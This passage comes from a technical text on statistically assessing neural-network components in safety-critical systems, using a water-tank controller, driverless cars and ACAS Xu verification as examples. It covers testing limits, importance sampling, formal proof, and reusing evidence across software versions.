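The methods so far treat the component as a sealed box and use each test once. Dong and colleagues try to get more from each labelled example by testing the network on many small variations of it. They divide the input space into cells and add up each cell's contribution:

P(wrong output) = sum over cells of (share of use) × (error rate in the cell)

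If one cell accounts for 1 per cent of use and has an error rate of 5 per cent, and the rest has an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the total is about 0.06 per cent, and most of it comes from the one bad cell. The method needs a trained classifier and a labelled dataset that represents the operational profile. It has four steps:

1. Make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that each cell should have a single right answer.
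2. Smooth the recorded data into a probability density, and use it to estimate each cell's share of use.
3. Feed the network random inputs from each cell and count the wrong answers. If the cell contains a recorded example, its label is the right answer. If the cell is empty, take the network's own majority answer as right. If the cell contains conflicting labels, set its error rate to 100 per cent.
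4. Multiply, add up the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on a problem with two numerical inputs and 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate was 0.489 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.490 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence. The network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the upper bound. The treatment of empty cells may partly explain the difference, because a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell is scored as fully correct there. The narrow bound covers errors in sampling and smoothing but not errors in the assumptions.

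Images have far too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image with an autoencoder, estimate the density of the compressed images, and test a random selection of cells around recorded images. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training cut the estimated error rate from 31.5 to 9.7 per cent, but the error rate on ordinary test images rose from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. The cell method assumes that all variations within a cell are equally likely. If small random changes to pixels are rare in real use, the ordinary test error may be a better basis for choosing between the networks.

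#### The underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The vehicle's network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The researchers traced how a misclassified object could lead the vehicle too close to the equipment, and used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to connect the network's error rate to that hazard. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error rate, but average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images.

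The ground vehicle was a real robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy could make the network less reliable overall, even if it became more robust to small disturbances.

Neither study compared the estimate with how often the vehicle failed on its missions. The closest check used a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, where the estimate matched one from 100,000 random samples. This supports the arithmetic for small models, but not the assumption that the data represent real use. Developers often collect equal amounts of training data for every class, although the classes do not occur equally often in service. Dong and colleagues also assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they accept is hard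 to justify.

The tank's controller has only five inputs, which suits the method, but it outputs valve positions and has no labels. The owner could replace the label with a simulation that starts the tank from a state in each cell and checks whether the level reaches 3.93 metres. The shares of use would be harder to estimate, because a year of records might cover only 3,000 of 100,000 cells. The smoothing in step 2 would then determine how much weight the other 97,000 get.

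### CUBICS: combining beliefs by situation

A coarser division is easier to fill with data. CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, divides the operating domain into situations that an engineer can name, such as rain at night. Its inputs are a list of conditions, a record of successes and failures in each, and an estimate of how often each occurs. For *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, it calculates

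belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. CUBICS then combines the situations into one overall figure, weighting each by how often it occurs. If the system is 80 per cent sure that it is in rain at night, a failure adds 0.8 to that situation's count and 0.2 to the counts for the alternatives.

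Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and, as they should, stayed more uncertain for rare situations. The team then applied CUBICS to the road-image network that had found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. For that situation, CUBICS gives a belief of 0.21, a disbelief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.08. The expected detection rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 44 per cent.

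Combining separate estimates for each situation gave the same overall detection rate as pooling the data, 65.3 per cent, but with 21 times the uncertainty. Pooling hides both the lack of data in rare situations and the doubt about how often they occur. Separate estimates also make it possible to recalculate the overall rate for a new place. If 10 per cent of the people a car had to detect were in fog at dawn or dusk, instead of about 0.1 per cent, the expected overall rate would fall to about 61 per cent.

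With very little data, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. CUBICS gives an expected detection rate of 33 per cent for this situation, though most people would say there is no real evidence for that figure. Starting from an assumed detection rate of 10 per cent would give 7 per cent, and starting from 90 per cent would give 60 per cent. A safety case should treat a situation with so little data as untested.

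The formulas assume that each situation has a constant failure rate and that every detection is an independent trial. Neither assumption is very plausible here. The roughly 24,650 people came from 10,000 images, and people in the same image share its light and weather, so the effective number of trials is smaller. Misses may also cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. The formulas count a miss the same whether the person is close to the car or far away. They also give old results as much weight as new ones, even if the network's performance has since drifted. Defining situations in more detail would help with some of these problems, but ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, most with almost no data.

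Herd and colleagues suggest gathering data in "shadow mode", where the component runs alongside the working system without affecting it. This suits a network that only detects people, but for the tank's controller it has the same weakness as replaying old records. The owner would need to collect records while the learned controller controls the tank, with the switch and trip in place.

Sorting those records by situation can change whether the controller is judged to meet the limit. If cold starts are 2 per cent of operation, 30 plant-years without a demand include only 0.6 years of cold starts. At 95 per cent confidence, the controller could still place up to five demands on the trip per year of cold-start running. While cold starts stay at 2 per cent, that is 0.1 demands per year of operation, which is within the limit. If they rose to 10 per cent, the upper bound from the same records would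 be 0.5 demands a year.

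## What testing cannot show, and what can supplement it

A company with 30 similar tanks could collect 30 plant-years of operation in one year, so testing can support a limit of 0.1 demands a year. It cannot support the limits that apply to the most critical systems. For an airliner, the usual figure is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By the zero-failure rule, a claim of that rate at 95 per cent confidence needs

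3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ per hour = 3 billion hours ≈ 340,000 years

of operation without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would still take 340 years. IEC 61508 gives the same three billion hours for SIL 4 in an annex, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even the figure of one in a billion leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That is the chance for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

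### The infeasibility results of 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined ways around this calculation and found none that worked. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

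Testing faster than real time helps in some cases. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing is no faster than real time. A program that gets one input a day and can process it in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing. But slow systems usually do more computing per input, and testers have to check every answer.

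A second idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

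Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it brings a smaller improvement. In one command and control system, increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

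Redundancy depends on the assumption that the redundant programs fail independently, which is just as hard to test. Suppose three separately written programs vote on an output once a second, and each is wrong once in a million times. If their failures were independent, the chance of system failure would be about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent per hour. To find out where in that range it lies, testers would have to observe joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

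Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a Bayesian could conclude. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should give the next *t* hours this chance of being free of failures:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and of another 10,000, 9 per cent. Someone can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of running a million more hours without failure only if they were almost that confident before the test.

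That prior belief could come from the developers' record, but records are short. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own. Combining a good record with a long test supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not one thousands of times stronger.

These results limit what anyone can show about a system before it enters service. The system may still be extremely reliable, and decades of use by a large fleet may eventually reveal that. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no program needs such a low failure rate. They cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which assessors could never assume a pfd better than 0.0001 for safety-critical software. The tank's design follows the same principle, because the owner can test the controller's demand rate and the trip's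 pfd separately against modest limits.

### How far driverless cars have come since 2016

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes similar calculations for driverless cars. It uses US averages of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
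|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human average, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent below the human average (80 per cent power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances for deaths. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use driving alone to show, before release, that their cars caused fewer deaths or injuries.

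Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles exceed every figure in the columns for injuries and crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company has more than 4,000 cars and drove 50 million of those miles in the second quarter of 2026, about nine times the pace of RAND's imagined fleet. At its second-quarter pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

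This doesn't establish the claim about deaths, which requires 275 million miles without one. *Data*, a report on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then struck and killed the rider. If an assessor counts one death for each of the two fatal crashes that Raifman mentioned, regardless of fault, the requirement rises to about 580 million miles. Driving the 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years at the 2026 pace, and would include about 99 deaths if the cars were exactly 20 per cent better than human drivers.

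The evidence on injuries is strong, but Waymo collected it by driving on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Waymo could not have had this evidence when it began service, and the next company will not have comparable evidence when it starts.

### Do software failures have a probability?

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because most calculations of software reliability assume a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure. Programs often break this assumption because they store information between runs. A program with a 16-bit counter may work correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

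They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. This objection applies to the tank because observing 30 tanks for a year provides 30 plant-years of data but does not show how the controller handles a valve that has collected deposits for ten years.

Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on better requirements, formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs) and a disciplined process such as DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which does not assign failure rates to software. They note that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been destroyed because software developed under this standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. In some accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

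*A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) replies that the objection mixes up misuse of a method, a badly chosen model and a shortage of evidence. Leaving 29 February out of a test is a textbook sampling mistake, and other models exist for cases where the chance of failure changes. The Bernoulli model is reasonable for a reactor protection system, whose demands may come a year apart. At Sizewell B, statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the primary protection system met its target. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) adds that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not meet the conditions for using the model.

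The reply is convincing for modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that citing 30 years of safe flying is a statistical argument without the calculation. The alternative that Daniels and Tudor recommend is even weaker for a learned component, because the component has no complete specification. The tank's safety case therefore needs the statistics, with careful attention to what the trials have in common.

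### Problems that learned components add

#### Using the same test again

A test that gives a bad controller a 5 per cent chance of passing works only if the owner runs it once. Suppose a controller exactly at the limit fails, and the developers retrain it and repeat the test until some version passes. If the new versions are no better than the first and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 will pass is

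1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 per cent

In practice most versions fail on the same difficult cases, which lowers this figure. But studying the failed cases and training on them raises it, because the controller can then pass the test without improving on anything else.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether years of reuse had made two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, unreliable as tests. They gathered new test images for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Networks that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, so the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. This is reassuring about reuse, but a careful attempt to repeat a test still changed the error rate by more than would be acceptable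 for most safety claims.

Reusing test cases undermines a test much more when a few failures can decide the result than when there are thousands of errors. The tank's owner should give the final test cases to someone outside the development team and replace the cases after each attempt.

#### Wrong labels

Testers usually check a learned component's outputs against labels that people have attached to the data, and some of those labels are wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. For ImageNet's validation set, the figure was at least 6 per cent.

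Suppose a network that reads signs is wrong on 10 of 10,000 images and people have mislabelled 100 others. The test reports about 110 errors, or 1.1 per cent, when the true rate is 0.1 per cent. A reviewer can recheck those 110 images and correct the count. Images where the label and the network are wrong in the same way are harder to find, because the test counts them as successes. Such errors can easily occur if the same people labelled the training data. To show at 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the apparent successes are really failures, the reviewer would have to recheck about 3,000 of them and find no mistakes.

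For the tank, the recorded level is the label. If the sensor read 20 millimetres low while the records were made, the training and test data contain the same error, and the test results will not show it.

#### Cases that nobody has recorded

A large dataset can still lack the events that matter. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If the plant's log contains 100 disturbances and eight kinds appear only once, the chance that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is about 8 per cent. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide disturbances into kinds, and it does not measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

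#### Results that expire

Daniels and Tudor note that any change to a program restarts the count of failure-free hours unless the developers can justify keeping the old ones. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat thorough retraining of a component, or a move to a new country, as changing the failure rate. If the tank's owner retrained the component every six months, they would need 60 tanks to collect 30 plant-years on a single version, and they would replace that version just as the test ended.

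Zhao and colleagues suggest one argument for keeping the old record. If simple safety subsystems determine most of the vehicle's overall failure rate, that rate may stay roughly constant while the learned component changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a retrained component can make different mistakes, which the subsystems may handle less well.

#### Errors that feed back

Replaying old records can even rank two controllers in the wrong order, because a controller's outputs have no effect on the recorded level. Suppose controller A always opens the valve 1 per cent too far, while controller B opens it 5 per cent too far one second and 5 per cent too little the next. In a replay, A's errors are a fifth the size of B's, so A ranks higher.

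When B runs the tank, its errors cancel out and the level moves by about a tenth of a millimetre. A lets in an extra 0.2 litres a second, which raises the level by 72 millimetres an hour. If A does not respond to the rise, the level reaches 3.93 metres in about 13 hours. To compare A and B properly, the owner needs a real or simulated tank.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

In a simulator, a learned controller's actions affect the situations it faces next, and engineers can test dangerous cases without harming anyone. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million, according to Zhao and colleagues. But if failures are very rare, nearly all simulated operation is still uneventful.

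Importance sampling reduces this waste by making dangerous conditions much more common than they are in reality. The testers then reweight the results, as they would for a test set with too many cold starts:

weight = (real probability of the conditions) / (probability used in the test)

Suppose one simulated day on the tank leads to a controller failure only if the outlet blocks and a severe surge arrives as well. The real chance of a blockage is 0.001 a day and that of a severe surge is 0.01, and the two are independent. The controller fails on half of the days with both. The true chance of failure is then

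0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 in a million per day

The testers raise both chances to 0.5 and run 1,000 days. About 250 days have both conditions and the controller fails on about 125 of them. Each failure has a weight of (0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5), or 0.00004, so the estimate is

125 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 5 in a million per day

The standard error is about 8 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 29 million days for the same precision, so the method is nearly 29,000 times faster.

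Importance sampling can also give a precise estimate of the failure rate that is far too low. Suppose the testers made cold starts 20 times rarer than in reality, to save time. A failure in a cold start would then count 20 times as much, but most series of 1,000 days would not contain one. The testers could not tell from those results that the estimate was too low. They have to know roughly which conditions cause failures before choosing which to make common, and a neural network could have an unexpected weakness in any of them.

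#### Speeding up tests of an automated vehicle

In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they could evaluate automated vehicles between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than by ordinary driving. They used reinforcement learning to train the simulated vehicles around the one under test. These vehicles drive normally most of the time but make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, when it is most likely to reveal a weakness. They removed uneventful moments from the training data to concentrate the training on critical ones. They then tested a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They weighted each result by how often human drivers make such moves.

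The gains vary widely between studies. In 2018 Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues reported that a different form of importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation for highway driving. Speed-ups are largest where failures are rarest and testers have a good idea of what causes them, so the speed-up in one study is a poor guide to the speed-up for another system.

#### What simulator errors do to the claim

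Running a simulation faster does not make the simulator more accurate. The tank estimate used a blockage chance of 0.001 a day, so if the real chance is 0.003, the estimate should be three times as high. It also assumed that blockages and surges are independent. If severe surges occurred on 20 per cent of the days with a blockage, perhaps because one burst of sediment causes both, failures would be 20 times as common as estimated.

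Omissions set a limit that no amount of computing can lower. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 something happens that the simulator does not represent, such as a sticking valve, and that the controller might fail on every such day. The simulated risk is 5 in a million, but the owner can claim no better than

0.0001 + 0.000005 ≈ 105 in a million per day

Even the figure of one in 10,000 needs evidence. To support it by comparing the simulator with the real tank, the owner would need about 30,000 days (82 plant-years) on which the two agreed. That is longer than the 30 plant-years needed to test the controller directly, so simulation cannot replace operation here. Simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses and for showing that the controller handles each condition the engineers can model well. Measurements from the real tank can then provide evidence of how often those conditions occur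 and how closely the simulated level follows the measured one.

### Proofs about neural networks

Testing samples some inputs, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a region, including infinitely many that nobody will ever test. A small example shows how. Suppose a tiny network sets the tank's valve from the level *L* in metres, using two units that each output zero whenever their sum is negative:

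h₁ = max(0, 10 × (L − 3))

h₂ = max(0, 5 × (3.5 − L))

valve opening in per cent = 95 − 10h₁ + 4h₂

The owner wants to prove that the valve is never more than 20 per cent open when the level is between 3.8 and 3.9 metres. In that range, h₁ is between 8 and 9 and h₂ is zero. The opening is therefore between 5 and 15 per cent, which proves the property.

A range from 3.4 to 3.6 metres is harder because h₂ is positive below 3.5 and zero above it. The verification program has to split the range at 3.5 and check each half separately. Each unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 units may produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools avoid most of these by calculating bounds that cover many cases at once, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

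#### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard test problem for these tools comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and six hidden layers with 300 units in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to each side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

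In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check properties of these networks. They proved that the 42 networks they examined never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and approaching. For another property, the program found an input for which one network gave advice that the property ruled out. Such a result is also useful, because it gives the developers an exact case to investigate.

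The proofs did not show that the aircraft would avoid each other, which depends on a series of advice and on how both aircraft move. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied this in 2022, assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable conditions, they found starting positions from which the networks' advice led to a collision. A network can therefore have many proven properties and still fail to prevent collisions.

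#### Proving what happens over time

To verify the closed loop, a program starts with a set of possible states, works out every output the network could give, and uses a model of the plant to find every state that could follow. It then repeats the calculation from the new set.

Suppose the tank starts between 2.9 and 3.1 metres. For those levels the network always sets an inflow between 8 and 12 litres a second, and the outflow is between 5 and 15. In ten seconds the level can change by at most 7 millimetres either way, so the new range is 2.893 to 3.107 metres. If the range kept growing at this rate, its upper end would pass 3.93 metres after about 20 minutes, and the proof would fail even if the real controller held the level perfectly. This is because the calculation no longer accounts for the link between high levels and low inflows. Dividing the range into narrower bands restores some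 of that information but takes more computing.

This is why closed-loop proofs lag far behind proofs about networks alone. The problems in the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights. For image networks, the property to be proved is usually that very small changes to a given picture do not change the network's answer. The closed-loop problems in the yearly ARCH competition involve much smaller systems, such as a quadrotor with 12 state variables over five seconds of flight.

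#### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the stated property, the stated inputs and the plant model. For image networks, the main difficulty is specifying the property. Nobody can write a formula for all images that contain a pedestrian, so tools prove that the network's output stays the same for images close to particular pictures. These proofs do not cover the new images of pedestrians that the system will encounter in use.

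The tank is a much better candidate for proof because it has five inputs and a simple law for the level. Its owner could try to prove that the level never reaches 3.93 metres as long as the outflow stays between 5 and 15 litres a second, the valve takes no more than 30 seconds to close and the level reading is within 20 millimetres of the truth. A successful proof would remove the controller's own errors under those conditions from the budget of 0.1 demands a year. Frozen sensors, jammed valves and blocked outlets break the conditions, so the owner would still need evidence about how often these faults occur and what the controller does when they happen.

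In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two general doubts about proofs. The first was that a proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this less likely. The second was that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. With neural networks, a common error in the description is that many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer in the plant rounds numbers.

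Proof is easier for the conventional parts around the network. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University on six automotive functions containing 48 deliberate errors. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. One of the tools, which used formal methods, also found an accidental 49th and took 60 to 80 per cent less time. Tudor's company makes that tool, and the trial was small, but it suggests that the tank's owner could use proof most easily on the program that compares the level with 3.93 metres and closes the valve.

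### Which doubts each kind of evidence removes

The owner can combine these kinds of evidence, provided each addresses a doubt the others leave open. For example, a second simulation with the same plant model adds little to the first, but a month of measurements on the real valve may add a great deal.

| Evidence | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free operation of one frozen version | Whether the failure rate is above roughly 3 divided by the time observed | Much lower rates, ageing equipment, new conditions and later versions |
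| Test cases that the developers have never seen | Whether the component only learned its training examples | Wrong labels, unrecorded events and the effects of its own actions |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors build up under the modelled conditions | Faults and behaviour missing from the simulator |
| Importance sampling | Whether rare combinations that the testers chose to emphasise cause failures too often | Wrong input probabilities, and failures in conditions that the tests made rare |
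| Proof about the network alone | Whether any input in the stated region breaks the stated property | Other inputs, missing properties and the effect of a series of outputs |
| Proof about the closed loop | Whether the modelled plant can reach a dangerous state from the stated starting states | Broken assumptions, such as a frozen sensor or a slower valve |
| Disciplined development of the conventional parts | Whether those parts meet their written requirements | Unsafe requirements, and whatever the network learned |

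## Using the old system's record, and arguing again after each change

The tank's old controller has years of records and the learned one has almost none. Engineers can use the old record to argue that the new controller is safe too, if they are confident that the old one was safe and that the new one is better. This argument has some merit, because engineers usually do improve what they replace. But a small doubt about either premise can cancel out the evidence from a long record.

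### What the argument supports before any tests

Littlewood and colleagues worked out what the argument supports when a new protection system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, replaces an old one. The assessor chooses a pfd *p* and supplies two numbers:

- *c* is the confidence that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old system's.
- α is the doubt about the old system, meaning the probability that its pfd is higher than *p*.

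The worst expected pfd for the new system follows in three steps:

1. The probability that the new system is no worse than the old one *and* the old one's pfd is at most *p* is at least c − α.
2. If both are true, the new pfd is at most *p*, so the worst case is exactly *p*.
3. Otherwise the assessor's beliefs put no limit on the new pfd, so the worst case is 1, a system that fails on every demand.

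worst expected pfd = (c − α) × p + (1 − c + α) × 1 = 1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

Suppose that *p* is 0.001 and α is 0.01. If *c* is 0.9, the worst expected pfd is 0.111, or one failure in nine demands. Even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the worst expected pfd is still 0.011, or 11 times *p*.

The assessor's two numbers do not rule out a shutdown system that fails every time. Nobody would install a system they thought might do that, so the assessor needs other evidence to rule it out.

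### What tests add

A few tests are enough to exclude the worst systems. With *c* at 0.9, ten demands without a failure reduce the bound from 0.111 to 0.0051, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. After 10,000 it rounds to 0.001, and further tests cannot bring it below 0.001 because the assessor's beliefs still allow both the old and new pfds to be exactly that value.

To get the bound below *p*, the assessor must justify a belief that the old system may be much better than *p*. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the old system is perfect (free of faults). With *c* at 0.9, the chance that both systems are perfect is at least 0.9 + 0.5 − 1, or 40 per cent. The bound then falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 tests and 0.000037 after 10,000.

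If the replacement is a neural network, these figures would imply at least a 40 per cent chance that it has no faults. An assessor who thinks a fault-free network is impossible cannot set *c* above 0.5, because the network is then worse than the old system whenever the old system has no faults. The more likely it is that the old system has no faults, the harder it is to claim that a learned one is no worse.

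### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

Suppose an assessor has a complete probability distribution for the old system's pfd and is certain that the new system is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old distribution as the prior for the new system is optimistic once tests begin, even though it gives the new system no credit for being better.

A small invented example shows why. The old system's pfd is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, and an assessor assumes the same for the new system. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can practically rule out 0.01, because a system with that pfd would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts. The expected pfd falls to about 0.0001.

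Suppose the new system is better, with a pfd of 0.001 where the old one would have had 0.01, and 0.0001 otherwise. The improvement makes a bad system harder to detect. Tests would have exposed a pfd of 0.01, but a system with a pfd of 0.001 passes 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time. The assessor therefore can't rule out a pfd of 0.001, and the expected pfd is 0.00036.

The table shows the size of the error for a smooth distribution with a mean of about 0.001, which Littlewood and colleagues use. Both columns assume that the new system is certainly no worse than the old one.

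| Tests without a failure | Expected pfd with the old distribution as prior | Worst expected pfd | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 | 2.9 |

The error is small after a short test and grows with the number of tests. Doubt about the improvement makes the error much larger. If *c* is 0.9, the worst expected pfd after 100,000 tests is 0.000114, nearly 13 times the figure from the old distribution.

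### Carrying a vehicle's record over to a new version

Developers of automated vehicles face this problem with every software update. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their earlier example for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the company needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the company needs 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80 per cent certainty it needs 170 million.

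The last figure is more than the 69 million miles that the old version needed when it started with no miles driven. For the old version, the assessor began 90 per cent confident that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the update is no less safe, the new version can only be said to have at least a 70 per cent chance of meeting the same goal. Anyone with direct evidence about the new version should include it, instead of relying on the old record alone.

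More good evidence about the old version can lower confidence in the new one. In an example from Salako and colleagues, the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and 90 per cent confident that each version meets its engineering goal. Confidence in the new version peaks when the old one has driven about 460 million miles without a death, and then falls. Such a long record suggests that the old version is extremely safe, and in the worst case, the 5 per cent chance that the new version is less safe falls entirely on the cases where the old version is extremely safe.

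The problem disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call unconditional improvement. Here the new version is no worse with probability *c* *whatever the old version's true pfd is*. As the old version's failure-free record grows, the worst-case confidence that the new pfd is at most *p* approaches

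c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the engineering goal and *n* is the number of demands (or miles) that the new version has handled without a failure. Before any new driving, this is simply *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.95, the goal is one death in 10 billion miles and the claim is one in 100 million. Reaching 99 per cent confidence then takes about 167 million miles without a death, compared with 242 million for an assessor who ignores the old record and starts at 90 per cent.

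Adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system is the clearest case of unconditional improvement, though the addition might introduce a design fault. A plug-in replacement built by better methods is not an unconditional improvement, because better methods produce better systems only on average and the old system may have been unusually good.

#### The same system in a new environment

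The mathematics also covers an unchanged system that moves to an environment where it should fail no more often. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a vehicle that has driven through a winter and is about to drive through a summer in the same city. Adverse scenarios fall from 14 to 9 per cent of the total, and they use this drop to motivate 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report 84 per cent confidence in the claim without a winter record and 90 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios.

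Salako and colleagues' formulas give lower figures for the same beliefs, about 83 and 85 per cent, so the winter record may help less than the example suggests. In both calculations, the benefit levels off as the winter record improves, and a better record cannot make up for doubt about whether summer is easier.

That doubt can be hard to judge. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4. The engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket was no harder on the platform than the old one.

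IEC 61508 is stricter and accepts "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too severe, because a small change usually makes old evidence only a little less relevant. Their view seems right for a conventional component with a small, traceable change, but the strict rule is easier to defend for a retrained network, where a small change in the training data can alter every output.

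### What could justify high confidence in a learned replacement

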